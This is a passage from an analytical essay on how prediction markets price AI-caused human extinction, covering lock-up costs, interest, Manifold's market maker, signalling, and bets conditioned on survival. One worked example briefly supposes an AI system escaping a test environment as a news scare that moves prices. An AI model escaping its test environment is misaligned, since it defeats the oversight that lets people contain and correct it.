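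For the same reason, we may learn little from the simulation about markets in which people do have such motives. Maresca acknowledges that language models may trade more rationally than humans, and that two years is short next to the decades that some contracts run. Maresca also dropped the most risk-averse traders after pilot runs because they hardly took part, although lock-up deters such people most. The remaining traders couldn't sell after the tenth round, so none of them faced the New York problem of needing cash for a better bet. The measured effect also depends on how the price is measured. When Maresca used the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell instead of the last trade, the extra error in the final round fell to 0.40 points and was no longer statistically significant.

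The result on participation is easier to believe, because it assumes only that traders prefer earning 4% to earning nothing. It also matters more for extinction markets, where the question is who would put in the extra money and which side they would bet on.

### Putting the two biases together

In the simulation, the winners could spend their money. In a market on extinction, the break-even price of YES is 0, so traders who care only about usable money push the price towards 0. If waiting for the payout costs them something, they stop pushing once the price falls to the price ceiling.

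The next table shows the prices that no trader can profit from correcting. It assumes that all traders put the chance of the event at 20% and can earn 4% elsewhere. For extinction, it also assumes that they would otherwise save the money.

| Years to settlement | Ordinary event | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% to 23.1% | 0 to 3.8% |
| 4 | 17.1% to 31.6% | 0 to 14.5% |
| 10 | 13.5% to 46.0% | 0 to 32.4% |
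| 25 | 7.5% to 70.0% | 0 to 62.5% |

For the ordinary event, the range always contains the 20% that traders believe, though over 25 years it becomes too wide to be of much use. If traders believed 40% instead, both ends of the range would move up. The ranges in the extinction column would stay the same, because they depend only on the interest rate and the time left. In the first two rows, they don't include 20%.

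One bias pushes the price down and the other stops it from falling all the way, but they would cancel out only by accident. If interest rates dropped from 4% to 2%, the ceiling on a four-year extinction contract would fall from 14.5% to 7.6%, even if nobody had learned anything new about AI. Below the ceiling, the price depends on people who buy YES for reasons other than the payout, and on how many others will sell to them for their own reasons.

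For traders who would otherwise spend the money, the upper limit is in the middle column, and it does rise with their estimate of the risk. But the sellers willing to accept the lowest price set the limit for everyone. If savers have enough money to meet the demand for YES, the spenders' beliefs do not affect the price.

A dollar version of Dillard's contract, priced at 14% with more than seventy years to run, would be far below its ceiling of about 94%. A NO share at 86 cents would earn its holder 0.2% a year. Dillard's actual contract uses mana, which can't earn bank interest but can earn a return in other bets. Manifold has also experimented with lending users mana so that long contracts tie up less of it, and more lending lowers the ceiling.

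Now suppose an exchange pays 4% on all positions, the same as traders can get elsewhere. For the ordinary event, waiting no longer costs either side anything. Anyone who thinks the price is wrong can expect to profit by trading, so every range in the middle column shrinks to a single value, 20%. Polymarket is aiming for this improvement when it says the interest is meant to "keep long-term pricing accurate".

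In a market on extinction, the same payment makes NO a better investment than the safe asset at any YES price above 0, so the ceiling falls to 0. YES buyers would collect interest while they were alive, but they could have earned that in a bank and kept their stake, so their break-even price is still 0. Every range in the right-hand column therefore shrinks to 0, whether traders believe the risk is 1% or 60%.

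Paying interest below the market rate removes part of the distortion. If the exchange invested the whole dollar behind each pair of shares at 3.25% and gave the winner the proceeds, while traders could earn 4% elsewhere, the ceiling on the YES price of a 25-year contract would fall from 62.5% to about 17%. Savers would have a reason to sell YES at any price above that. The price could drop by 40 points within days of the exchange announcing this policy, and anyone who read it as a probability of extinction would think the world had become much safer.

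## Explaining an observed price: too low, noise or signalling

A YES share on extinction is worth nothing to someone who holds it until settlement, yet Manifold users have been buying such shares for years. The table shows what they paid. The prices for the two nearest deadlines come from the list of related contracts on the page for *Public opinion, late 2025*, a Manifold contract about a survey. Most of the others come from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a LessWrong post that compares forecasts on Manifold and Metaculus.

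| AI wipes out humanity before | YES price | Date of the price |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1% | January 2025 |
| 2030 | 4% to 5% | Early 2025 |
| 2030, in a contract that Manifold cancels in 2027 | 13% | Early 2025 |
| 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 (four contracts) | 12% to 13% each | Early 2025 |
| 2100 (Dillard's contract) | 14% | June 2026 |

By June 2026, the 814 traders in Dillard's contract had traded about 4.2 million mana, or roughly 5,000 each. (This counts the same mana again every time it changes hands.)

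We can read prices like these in three ways. They may be too low, because the incentives keep them below what traders believe. They may be noise from small or careless bets. Or they may be signalling, with people paying to make their opinions public. To choose between these readings, we need to know why anyone buys YES.

### Buying YES to sell it later

Some buyers hope to sell after alarming news. Suppose it goes like this:

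1. Ana buys 100 YES shares at 14%, for 14 mana.
2. An AI system escapes from a test environment and the story makes the front pages. Ben buys Ana's shares for 20 mana, so Ana has made 6.
3. Worse news follows, and Chloe buys the shares from Ben for 25 mana. Ben has made 5.

Chloe can hope to sell in a third scare, but somebody will be holding the shares at the deadline. If it is Chloe, she loses the 25 mana she paid. Ana and Ben's combined profit is 11 of that, and the other 14 went to whoever sold to Ana, so the three together have lost what Ana paid.

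Buying YES to resell it later fails as a plan if every trader reasons ahead. If a contract ends on 31 December 2029, nobody who wants usable winnings will buy YES that day, because they would have no one to sell it to. Traders on 30 December know this, so they won't buy either. The same reasoning rules out 29 December, and so on back to today. Tirole (1982) proved a general version in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*: a finite number of fully rational traders with the same initial beliefs can't keep a price above an asset's value just by hoping to resell it.

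Real traders don't reason back that far. In *Bubbles, Crashes, and Endogenous Expectations in Experimental Spot Asset Markets*, Smith, Suchanek and Williams (1988) had volunteers trade a share over 15 or 30 rounds. The share paid a random dividend after each round, and everybody knew the odds, so they could work out the average value of the remaining dividends. In 14 of the 22 experiments, the price still rose well above that value and then crashed. Bubbles were less common among experienced traders, but they didn't disappear.

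Resale can also raise prices when traders think ahead, as long as they disagree. *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations* (Harrison and Kreps, 1978) showed this for ordinary shares. The investors in its model disagreed about future dividends. Traders in an extinction market can all agree that the payout is worthless, but still disagree about when somebody will want YES for another reason.

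Suppose people who want to make a point will pay 20 cents for a YES share after a scare, but nothing without one. Ana thinks there is a 50% chance of a scare in 2027 and, if none comes, a 10% chance in 2028. Ben thinks the chance is 10% in 2027 and, if none comes, 50% in 2028. If they could sell only after a scare, the share would be worth 11 cents to each of them. But if 2027 passes without a scare, Ben will pay Ana up to 10 cents for it. That makes the share worth 15 cents to Ana today (half of 20 plus half of 10), which is more than the 11 cents either would pay if they couldn't sell to each other.

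Harrison and Kreps assumed that nobody can bet on a fall in the price. Anyone on Manifold can do so by buying NO, but at these prices that ties up more than 80 cents per share to win less than 20. So resale can magnify the demand from people who want to make a point. If everybody knew there were no such people, the price would unravel to 0 again.

Yudkowsky tried to make resale the whole purpose of his contract in the table. Manifold cancels it in 2027, three years before its deadline, and returns all traders' stakes. Until then, traders who have bought low and sold higher can use the profit for other bets. Because of the refund, YES holders don't lose their stakes by waiting, and the price need not unravel to 0. The refund also means that NO holders gain nothing by waiting, so nothing pulls the price towards the true risk, and traders who want a profit can only guess what others will pay.

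### Opinions, campaigns and spare mana

According to Manifold, its users compete for "social prestige and a sense of progression". A YES share on extinction can bring prestige because it is a dated record that the holder was worried early. Harford lists small talk, attention and reputation as common reasons for forecasting, and notes that a forecast can build a reputation without being right. Roger Babson, who sold economic forecasts in the early 20th century, based them on Newtonian ideas that didn't work especially well, but he succeeded by advertising the forecasts that came true.

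A trader may also want to change what other people think. Someone who campaigns for AI regulation might buy YES to give journalists a higher number to quote, even if they think that number is too high. Someone who sells AI products might buy NO to push the number down. People have already moved the price of contracts on the return of Jesus Christ because they had something to gain from the number. *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, a post by a member of the forecasting group Sentinel, warns that forecasts can serve as propaganda if whoever runs them asks leading questions or picks sympathetic forecasters.

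Other traders don't think about it much. In January 2025, Manifold was offering newcomers 1,000 mana, so someone could bet 20 on extinction as a joke and hardly notice the loss. NO buyers can be just as casual. A reader of the Sentinel post had seen people bet against extinction with the words "free internet points, if I'm wrong I'm dead". They understood that they wouldn't be alive to regret losing, but overlooked that a contract for 2100 would lock up their mana until then.

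### How the starting pool affects the price

A trader on Manifold doesn't need to find another person who wants the opposite share, because the site uses an automated market maker, a program that holds a pool of shares and always offers to trade, at a price that depends on what is in the pool. Manifold's program is a version of the one from Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Manifold (prediction market)* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

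In the simplest version, a market opens with equal numbers of YES and NO shares, say 100 of each, which cost its creator 100 mana. The YES price is the number of NO shares divided by the total, so it starts at 50%. After every trade, the product of the two numbers must still be 10,000. Suppose someone spends 10 mana on YES. The program turns the 10 mana into 10 YES shares and 10 NO shares and keeps the NO shares, so it now has 110 NO shares. It can keep only 90.9 YES shares (10,000 divided by 110), so the buyer gets the other 19.1. The YES price is now 54.8%.

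If nobody trades, the price stays at 50% and doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. Kendiukhov announced a new market of this kind while it was still empty, and called its probabilities "meaningless".

The program also makes low prices expensive to maintain. The next table shows the cost of moving the YES price in a pool that opened with 100 mana.

| Move in the YES price | What the trader buys | Cost in mana |
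|---|---|---|
| From 50% to 14% | NO | 148 |
| From 14% to 3% | NO | 321 |
| From 3% back to 14% | YES | 23 |

A trader who buys NO until the price falls from 14% to 3% spends 321 mana and receives 344 in 2100 if humanity survives, a gain of 7% over more than seventy years. Anyone can then return the price to 14% by buying YES for 23 mana. Both amounts grow in proportion to the pool, so lowering the price to 3% always takes about 14 times as much mana as raising it back. A few careless or determined people can therefore keep a price in the teens even if most traders think it should be near 3%.

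A small market that Kendiukhov created shows how little trading it can take to move a price. Manifold's *If AI wipes out humanity, which organization(s) will be primarily responsible* is about who would build the AI, not whether extinction happens, but a program sets its prices in the same way. In April 2026, it had eight traders and 446 mana of trading, and OpenAI was at 24%. By May, it had one more trader and 50 more mana of trading, and OpenAI was at 48%. NVIDIA, Amazon and a decentralised open-source project had dropped from 28% to 20%, and Microsoft from 20% to 15%.

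The market's 13 answers seem to share a pool of 325 mana, or 25 each. Under the formula, a 10-mana bet in a pool that size would produce each of the five changes, and five such bets add up to the 50 mana of new trading. One newcomer therefore seems to have doubled OpenAI's price with 10 mana, 1% of what Manifold had been offering people to sign up. A headline in May could have reported that, according to the market, OpenAI was now twice as likely to end the world.

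### What each reading predicts

The three readings lead to different expectations about what we should see.

| | Too low | Noise | Signalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price level | Below what the same traders would say if asked | Different for contracts that ask nearly the same thing | Close to the opinions that active traders express in public |
| Later deadlines | Higher prices, but still below belief | No clear order | Whatever people say about when the danger will come |
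| Alarming news | Small rises, which NO buyers soon reverse | Jumps when someone happens to bet, with or without news | Rises with publicity, even if the news contains nothing new |
| Who holds the shares | Many NO holders looking for profit, some of whom expect extinction | A handful of people with small stakes | YES holders known for their views, who rarely sell |

Unlike all of these, resellers would buy YES in quiet periods and sell when the topic made headlines. Manifold shows who holds shares in a contract, so a reader could check for this pattern over time, although the list of holders doesn't show why they traded.

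The row on deadlines is the easiest to misread. It is natural to think that if a contract for 2030 costs less than one for 2060, traders must be pricing the risk sensibly, because more can go wrong in a longer time. But the price ceiling also rises with the deadline. If the risk is *h* in every year, the chance of extinction within *T* years is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*

A yearly risk *h* of 3.85% gives the same price, at every deadline, as the ceiling set by traders who can earn 4% a year elsewhere. Those prices could come from people who believe in that risk and trade on it. They could also come from people who are certain that AI is harmless but won't buy NO for a return below 4% a year, if enough others buy YES as a joke to push it up to the ceiling. Nobody could tell the two cases apart by comparing prices across deadlines.

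A change in the return on other uses of the money would distinguish the two markets. If Manifold began paying interest on positions, or lent traders more mana against them, prices would fall in the second market, but traders in the first would have no reason to push prices down.

### Applying the tests

The short contracts in the first table have this problem. A NO share in the 2026 contract, bought at a YES price of 1% with a year to go, earned about 1%. A NO share in the 2030 contract, bought at a YES price of 5% with five years to go, also earns about 1% a year. The two prices fit equally well with traders who believe AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone in any given year, or with traders who see no such risk but want a return of 1% a year on their mana.

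The long contracts don't fit the lock-up explanation. With YES at 12% to 13%, a NO share earns about 0.4% a year until 2060 and about 0.1% a year until 2150. A trader who wants 1% a year would refuse to buy NO in the 2060 contract until YES reached 29%, and in the 2150 contract until it reached 71%. Manifold's loans may make the lock-up matter less. Even so, people buying NO at these prices can hardly be doing it for the return. They may be stating an opinion too, or collecting what look like free points without considering how long they must wait.

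The nearly equal prices from 2060 to 2150 could reflect a real belief. Many people who worry about AI expect the dangerous period to come soon, and *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus users thought an AI catastrophe on this scale, if it happened, was most likely around 2031. Someone with that view should give almost the same answer for 2060 and 2150, but so should someone who answers "about one in eight" to any question about the distant future. The pattern is unlikely to be pure noise, because four separate contracts would rarely be within a point of each other by chance, though a single trader who wanted the prices to match could keep them that close.

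At first sight, the level of the prices counts against the "too low" reading, because they are higher than most forecasts that people make without staking anything. Metaculus users put the chance that AI cuts the population below 5,000 by 2100 at 2%. Harford cites the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Killing everyone is harder than killing a billion people, yet the price for 2030 was about ten times as high as the 0.5% figure. The dates differ, but not by enough to explain the gap.

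The reading can still be true of Manifold's own traders, if they are more worried than other forecasters. Yudkowsky's contract is the best evidence for this. In early 2025, it stood at 13%, while Martin Randall's contract, which has the same deadline but pays NO holders in the usual way, stood at 5%. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* suggests that the reward for buying NO may have pushed Randall's price down. If so, 13% is nearer to what traders believed, and the usual rules lowered the price by eight points.

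The post offers another explanation: people who share Yudkowsky's views are more likely to find his contract. That would raise its price even if incentives had no effect, and one pair of contracts can't separate the two explanations. A better experiment would send visitors to one version or the other at random.

Noise is easy to find in the smaller contracts. The same post reports a series about AI disasters before 2029 in which a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths was priced higher (56%) than one with at least 1,000 (55%). Each of those contracts had fewer than 15 traders. A comment under Manifold's *Will humanity go extinct before 2030* describes a similar mistake, in which extinction from any cause was priced lower than extinction from AI alone, even though the first includes the second.

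The commenter, a user called jack, wasn't surprised. He blamed bad incentives and the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a general one that includes it. Someone could have bought YES on extinction from any cause and NO on extinction from AI for less than 1 mana, and received 1 mana if humanity survived. But a price gap of a point or two would have earned them very little after years of waiting.

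Forecasts without stakes can be inconsistent too, so the blame can't all fall on the market. Around 2023, jack multiplied five forecasts from Metaculus:

- a 50% chance of a weak form of general AI by the beginning of 2027
- a 48% chance of superintelligence within three years after that
- a 50% chance that the arrival of superintelligence goes badly
- a 75% chance that an AI catastrophe, if there is one, kills at least 95% of people
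- a 40% chance that humanity dies out after such a loss

The product is 3.6%, for a route to extinction that would mostly play out within the decade. When Metaculus asked directly about extinction from any cause by 2100, the answer was 1.4%. As jack said, the steps don't fit together exactly and the true product would probably be higher, which would widen the gap. So people give different answers when someone splits the question into parts, even when they don't have to buy anything.

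Noise is a less convincing explanation for the price of Dillard's contract. After so much trading, the price no longer depends much on where it opened, and a newcomer with 10 mana would barely move it. The most likely explanation for the 14% is that people on both sides are mainly expressing opinions, since neither side earns a decent return. But the incentives still favour NO, so traders who also care about profit are probably pushing the price below what the group as a whole believes. The size of this effect is unknown, and it could be one percentage point or twenty.

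### The headlines of September 2026

The response of prices to news would be a better test, and there was plenty of news in September 2026. On 8 September, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months there and three years at OpenAI. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that he and his colleagues did believe AI could kill all humans, and gave his estimate of more than 10%. According to The Ringer's *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (2026), every major publication and television news platform covered the story, and the media quoted Hubinger's number as if it had scientific weight, although he seemed to have "pulled it out of thin air".

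The prices in the first table are all from June 2026 or earlier, so they can't show whether the extinction contracts moved after 8 September. A chart of prices before and after that date could be very informative, but a rise alone wouldn't mean that traders had discovered a greater risk.

One reason is that Hubinger's number was hardly new. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that Hinton had already estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%, and that Elon Musk had put it as high as 20%. Ten percent in ten years, spread evenly, is about 5% in five years, which is what the 2030 contract cost at the start of 2025. A trader who had followed the debate would have had little reason to change their mind on learning that an Anthropic researcher held this view. More people were now thinking about the risk, so a jump in the price would fit signalling better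 than learning.

A chart of several contracts would be more useful than a chart of one. If traders had come to believe that the risk over the next ten years was five points higher, the contracts for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 should all have risen by nearly five points, because each includes those ten years. If people had arrived from the news and bet on the first contract they found, that contract's price would have jumped, its number of traders would have risen, and the other prices would have lagged behind. A price that jumped on 9 September and slid back over the following weeks would suggest that resellers had sold, or that traders had bought NO once the excitement faded.

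The timing of trades also helps explain a price, because Manifold users can be quick to trade when they have a chance of winning. *A Manifold market leaked the AI extinction statement* describes a trader who had signed a public statement on extinction risk and had heard a rumour that it would come out at 2 a.m. She stayed up refreshing the page and bet as soon as the statement was public. A price reaction within minutes would point to traders like her, who expected to sell to slower ones, while a reaction spread over days would fit newcomers with opinions.

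Even a perfect price chart would be hard to interpret. In the week after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies agreed. That might have made people more afraid, because company leaders were now giving the warnings, or less afraid, because a slowdown had become more likely. If the price hardly moved, the two effects could have cancelled out, or traders might not have been paying attention.

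People suspected Hubinger's motives too. According to Axios, many treated his post as either a communications disaster or deliberate fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Buying YES shares wouldn't have shown what his motives were, because at 14% a thousand shares cost roughly 140 mana, which someone could pay out of conviction or for publicity.

### Are these markets polls weighted by play money?

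Traders often say that they are signalling. A reader of Kendiukhov's post writes that these markets "effectively serve as mana-weighted polls" and advises caution in reading the results. Describing the price as a poll result is more accurate than calling it a probability, and it explains why people buy shares that can't pay out and why prices on long contracts don't reflect the cost of waiting.

But it would be an odd poll. A pollster tries to find a representative sample and asks each person once, whereas people on Manifold choose themselves and can vote as often as they like. Someone who thinks the risk is exactly 14% has no reason to trade when the price is 14%, so their opinion doesn't affect it, while someone who thinks the risk is 90% may keep buying until they run out of mana or lose interest. Bets made years ago by people who have since forgotten about the site still affect the price,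 because the program doesn't move it back when they leave.

A mana also moves the price further on one side than on the other. In the pool that opened with 100 mana, nine people who thought the price should be 3% could bring it down from 14% by spending 36 mana each. A tenth person could then return it to 14% for 23 mana, less than any of the others had spent. If all ten had entered a number on Metaculus instead, the median would have been 3%.

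A reader could correct for some of this by ignoring contracts with only a few dozen traders, comparing several deadlines, and checking whether a handful of people hold most of the YES shares. They could also ask the holders what probability they would give. If most answers were higher than the price, the price would understate that group's beliefs, and the gap would be a first measurement of how much the missing payout matters.

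The holders might not answer truthfully, though. A pessimist who thinks the probability of extinction is 40% and a campaigner who thinks it is 5% but wants a worrying headline can buy the same shares on the same day, hold them for the same time, and give the same answer when asked.

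## Correcting contracts on events linked to extinction

Extinction risk can affect the price of a contract that doesn't mention extinction. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die lands on 4, 5 or 6, so it should cost 50 cents. Now suppose everyone on Earth dies if the die lands on 1. A trader who would otherwise have saved the stake can ignore that face, because their money would be worthless whether or not they had bet. Three of the other five faces win, so the contract is worth 60 cents to that trader, although the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is still 50%.

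The same thing can happen with a contract on a war, a pandemic or a new law. The price will be higher than the event's probability if humanity is more likely to survive when the event happens than when it doesn't, and lower if humanity is less likely to survive.

### The price of a bet that extinction would cancel

Let E be the event in the contract and X be extinction before settlement. A trader who would otherwise save the money buys a YES share at price *q*. If humanity survives and E happens, they gain 1 − *q*. If humanity survives and E doesn't happen, they lose *q*. Extinction leaves them no worse off than if they hadn't bet. They break even when

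P(E and not X) × (1 − *q*) = P(not E and not X) × *q*

The two probabilities add up to P(not X), so

*q* = P(E and not X) / P(not X) = P(E given not X)

This is the survival-conditional probability, the chance of the event given that humanity isn't extinct by settlement. SIPTA's *Conditional probabilities and the value of information* (2022) explains the older, more general result, which the statistician Bruno de Finetti established. If a bet is void unless some condition holds, its fair price is its expected value given that condition. Here the condition is survival, which the contract doesn't state.

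Bayes' theorem puts the price in a more convenient form:

P(E given not X) = P(E) × (1 − P(X given E)) / (1 − P(X))

A trader can now calculate the break-even price of a YES share from the ordinary probability of the event, the overall risk of extinction, and the risk of extinction if the event happens. If the event has no connection with extinction, the two risks are equal and the price is P(E). If the event is extinction itself, P(X given E) is 1 and the price is 0.

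### James Bond and Taiwan

Suppose a trader thinks there is a 67% chance that the next James Bond will be British, and a contract on this costs 67 cents. They also think humanity has a 10% chance of dying out before the contract settles, but only 5% if Bond is British, perhaps because that would be a calmer world. The contract is worth 67 × 0.95 / 0.90 = 70.7 cents to them.

Recovering the probability from the price requires doing the calculation in reverse. If every trader had already made this correction, a price of 67 cents would mean they gave a British Bond a 63.5% chance.

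A Chinese invasion of Taiwan has a more plausible link to extinction from AI. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips, mostly in Taiwan, so a war there could delay AI considerably. Suppose a contract on an invasion within a year trades at 9 cents, and a trader agrees with that price. The trader thinks there is a 15% chance that AI with human-level general abilities arrives within the year, and a 20% chance that such AI would kill everyone if it arrived, which makes the risk of extinction 3%. If an invasion cut the chance of such AI arriving to 1%, the risk would fall to 0.2%.

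The contract is worth 9 × 0.998 / 0.97 = 9.26 cents to this trader, about a quarter of a cent more than it costs. In an account that pays 4%, the 9 cents would earn more than that in a year.

A longer contract leaves more time for AI to become dangerous, but it also locks up the money for longer. The Jerusalem Post's *US officials deem Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely before 2028, sources say* (October 2026) gives a reason to look further ahead, so suppose our trader considers a four-year contract instead. It costs 20 cents, and they put the risk of extinction at 20% overall and 10% if China invades. The correction raises the contract's value to 22.5 cents, but 20 cents in the account would grow to 23.4 cents over the same four years.

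### How large the risk has to be

The next table shows the survival-conditional probability of an event with a 50% chance of happening.

| Risk of extinction before settlement | If the event halves the risk | If the event removes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.3% | 50.5% |
| 3% | 50.8% | 51.5% |
| 10% | 52.8% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 56.3% | 62.5% |
| 40% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

When the chance of extinction before a contract settles is below about 10%, the correction is small compared with the other errors in these prices. On Intrade, contracts priced at 20% were about five points too high for reasons unrelated to extinction. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade comes to a little over 1% a year, so someone who shares his view should correct a one-year contract by about half a cent at most.

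Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, the market price equals the event's true probability, and the exchange pays no interest on positions. Even if the event would remove the risk of extinction completely, a YES buyer profits from the correction only if that risk is above 3.85% a year. If the event would only halve the risk, the risk must be at least 7.4% for a one-year contract.

Most people don't believe the risk is that high, and those who do may disagree about which way to correct the price. A law on AI safety could be a sign that governments have been careful for some time, which would make extinction before the law passes less likely. It could also be a sign that companies have been racing to build dangerous systems and have frightened politicians into acting. At an overall risk of 10%, a trader who thinks the event halves the risk would value a 50-cent contract at 52.8 cents,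 and one who thinks it doubles the risk would value it at 44.4 cents.

### Extinction has to come before settlement

Imagine a button that launches every American nuclear missile exactly three weeks after the president presses it. A contract pays $1 if the president presses it by the end of the year, and the chance of that is 50%. Pressing it has a 10% chance of killing everyone.

In the formula, X has to mean extinction before settlement. The exchange would settle this contract as soon as the president pressed the button, while everybody was still alive, so that risk is 0 and the contract is worth 50 cents. If we counted later extinction as X, the overall risk would be 5% and the formula would give 50 × 0.90 / 0.95 = 47.4 cents. A trader who relied on this might sell YES shares at 49 cents, expecting a profit, but would lose money on average.

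An AI safety law may well save humanity later, but that is no reason to correct the price of a contract on its passage, because the exchange settles the contract on the day the law passes. Only the risk of extinction before that day matters, so the correction depends on what the law's passage implies about the risk in the preceding months.

In three weeks, a trader could spend a few hundred dollars but not enjoy a pension. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* (the EMH is the theory that market prices already reflect what investors know) argues that investors who expect AI to transform the world soon won't value later profits, because by then they will be either dead or extremely rich. A trader may therefore also care about what happens after settlement, which the formula leaves out.

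### The stake has to come from savings or a loan

The formula also works only for money the trader would otherwise have saved. In the Bond example, someone who would otherwise have spent the money gives up 67 cents' worth of enjoyment for a 63.7% chance (67% × 0.95) of a dollar they can use. They should buy YES only below 63.7 cents and NO only when YES is above 73.7 cents, so they shouldn't trade at 67 cents, even though a saver would buy YES at that price.

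A spender could borrow the stake instead, as long as the loan falls due after settlement. If humanity dies out, nobody repays anything. If humanity survives, someone who borrowed 67 cents at 4% for a year owes 69.7 cents and receives 70.7 cents on average from the contract. A second year of interest would turn that average profit of one cent into a loss.

Pessimists may have more savings than their beliefs suggest. A commenter on *You can't really bet on doom* argues that someone who sees a 95% chance of the universe disappearing overnight should plan for the 5% chance that it survives, since they will then want a pension. The post notes that even people who learn they have a fatal illness change their spending surprisingly little, apart from medical costs.

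### When the event changes what money is worth

*A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen and Pennock, 2012) gives a more general rule. The break-even price of an outcome is its probability times the value of an extra dollar in that outcome, divided by the sum of these products over all outcomes. Chen and Pennock call the result a risk-neutral probability, and *Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) interprets Polymarket prices this way.

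In Chen and Pennock's model, the value of an extra dollar depends on how much money the trader already has. We can extend the rule to cases where it also depends on whether the trader is alive. If a dollar is worth *a* on average when E happens and *b* when it doesn't, the break-even price is

*q* = P(E) × *a* / (P(E) × *a* + (1 − P(E)) × *b*)

If *b* is 1, this is the earlier formula with *a* in place of *v*. When extinction is the only thing that affects the value of money, *a* is the chance of surviving to settlement if E happens and *b* is the chance if it doesn't, so the result is again the probability conditional on survival.

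A severe pandemic shows why the extra step matters. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills half of humanity. They also think it would set back AI and so lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 2%. If they expected to live through the pandemic, the contract would be worth 10.8 cents to them. But they have a 50% chance of dying in it and no heirs, which halves *a* from 0.98 to 0.49 and makes the contract worth only 5.7 cents.

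### Betting on policies that protect people

In 2026, Simon Lermen, who writes about AI risk, proposed that pessimists bet that governments will adopt policies that would prevent or delay extinction, such as a national moratorium on building data centres or an agreement between the US and China on advanced AI. A pessimist wins money if the policy is adopted, and expects to live long enough to use it. If the policy fails, they lose money that they didn't expect to have much time to spend.

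The correction applies even if extinction would come after settlement, because pessimists care how long they will have to use the money. Suppose a pessimist gives a moratorium a 10% chance and expects a dollar to be worth twice as much to them if it passes. Then *a* is 2, *b* is 1, and they break even at 18 cents. Someone who also thinks the chance is about 10% but doesn't share their fears can sell them shares at 15 cents, and both expect to gain, whereas a contract on extinction offers pessimists no such trade.

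The same idea is familiar to people who invest money they plan to give away. *Mission-correlated investing* defines its subject as any strategy that "produces more money in worlds where money is relatively more valuable".

The stake is still a problem in Lermen's bet. If the pessimist would otherwise spend the money now, and a dollar is worth as much to them today as it would be after a moratorium, they should pay no more than 10 cents. As with Colbourn's bet, a commenter pointed out that the money could support the campaign instead.

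The contracts on offer may also be a poor match for the policies. Struct's *AI data center moratorium passed before 2027?* describes a Polymarket contract that pays if a law suspends approvals for new AI data centres "anywhere in the United States". A moratorium in a single state could be enough to trigger payment, and companies could respond by building in another state, so a pessimist who won the bet would have little reason to expect to live longer.

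### Money may be worth most when policy half succeeds

Another reply was that money may not be worth more when protective policies pass. A donation adds little if excellent policies pass, because humanity is then safe, or if no policy comes close to passing, because humanity is then doomed. Money does the most good in between, when a modest policy passes or a bill narrowly fails.

Lermen was thinking of money people spend on themselves, which is more useful to someone who expects to live longer. But if good policy leads to AI that serves everyone and makes most goods abundant, a few extra dollars may hardly matter.

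The next table gives invented numbers for a donor who is considering a contract on whether Congress passes any moratorium at all.

| Outcome | Chance | Value of a dollar to the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong moratorium | 5% | 0.5 |
| Weak moratorium | 15% | 2 |
| Bill narrowly fails | 20% | 2 |
| Nothing close to passing | 60% | 0.5 |

The chance of a moratorium is 20%, but the donor would pay up to 32 cents for YES. If we swap the chances of a strong and a weak moratorium, the total chance is still 20%, but the break-even price falls to 20 cents, which matches that chance. So the donor needs to estimate both whether a moratorium will pass and how strong it would be.

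Writers on charitable investing haven't settled how the value of money changes with AI. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?* (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with donations) suggests that donations are probably needed most if advanced AI goes badly. A donor who agreed might bet against the moratorium so as to have more money if it fails. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* found "no clear answer" on how the usefulness of money depends on AI progress, and mostly assumed a straight-line relationship.

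### What these bets do to the policy and its forecast

A bet on a policy also gives both sides a reason to interfere with it. If a pessimist spends $100 on YES shares at 10 cents each, the holder of the matching NO shares will be $1,000 better off if the policy fails than if it passes. The pessimist has an equally large reason to help it pass but already wanted that, whereas the NO holder might not have cared before. At present the sums are too small to matter much. Struct's page shows 260 traders and about $38,000 of trading in the data-centre contract, which wouldn't fund lobbying for long.

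Small markets are easier to distort. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* found that 80% of Polymarket's markets on that year's congressional races had fewer than 100 participating accounts, and warned that a little new money could swing the odds. In a market that size, a few pessimists willing to pay 18 cents for a moratorium contract with a 10% chance of paying out could raise its price, and journalists might report that a moratorium had become more likely.

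Other traders wouldn't necessarily correct this. If the contract had three years to run and paid no interest, a trader who thought the event had a 10% chance of happening and could earn 4% a year elsewhere wouldn't buy NO until YES reached 20 cents.

One reader of Lermen's proposal wondered whether the distortion could reveal how worried traders are. If many contracts on protective policies traded at 18 cents and only 10% of the policies passed, we could infer that a dollar was worth about twice as much to traders when a policy passed as when it failed. But Intrade's political markets had a similar gap, which fear of extinction is unlikely to explain.

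## Setting up a bet that pays the pessimist first

Pessimists can't collect winnings after extinction, so in a prepaid bet the optimist pays the pessimist today. If humanity survives to an agreed date, the pessimist pays back a larger sum, and the optimist is alive to receive it. If everyone dies before then, the pessimist has at least had the money to spend.

### Gold now, more gold later

Yudkowsky proposed a bet of this kind in 2007, with gold in place of dollars. Suppose one person expects gold to become worthless in 2020, because the world as we know it will have ended, and another expects this to happen in 2030. From 2010 to 2020, the second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year. From 2020 to 2030, the first pays the second two ounces a year for as long as gold keeps its value.

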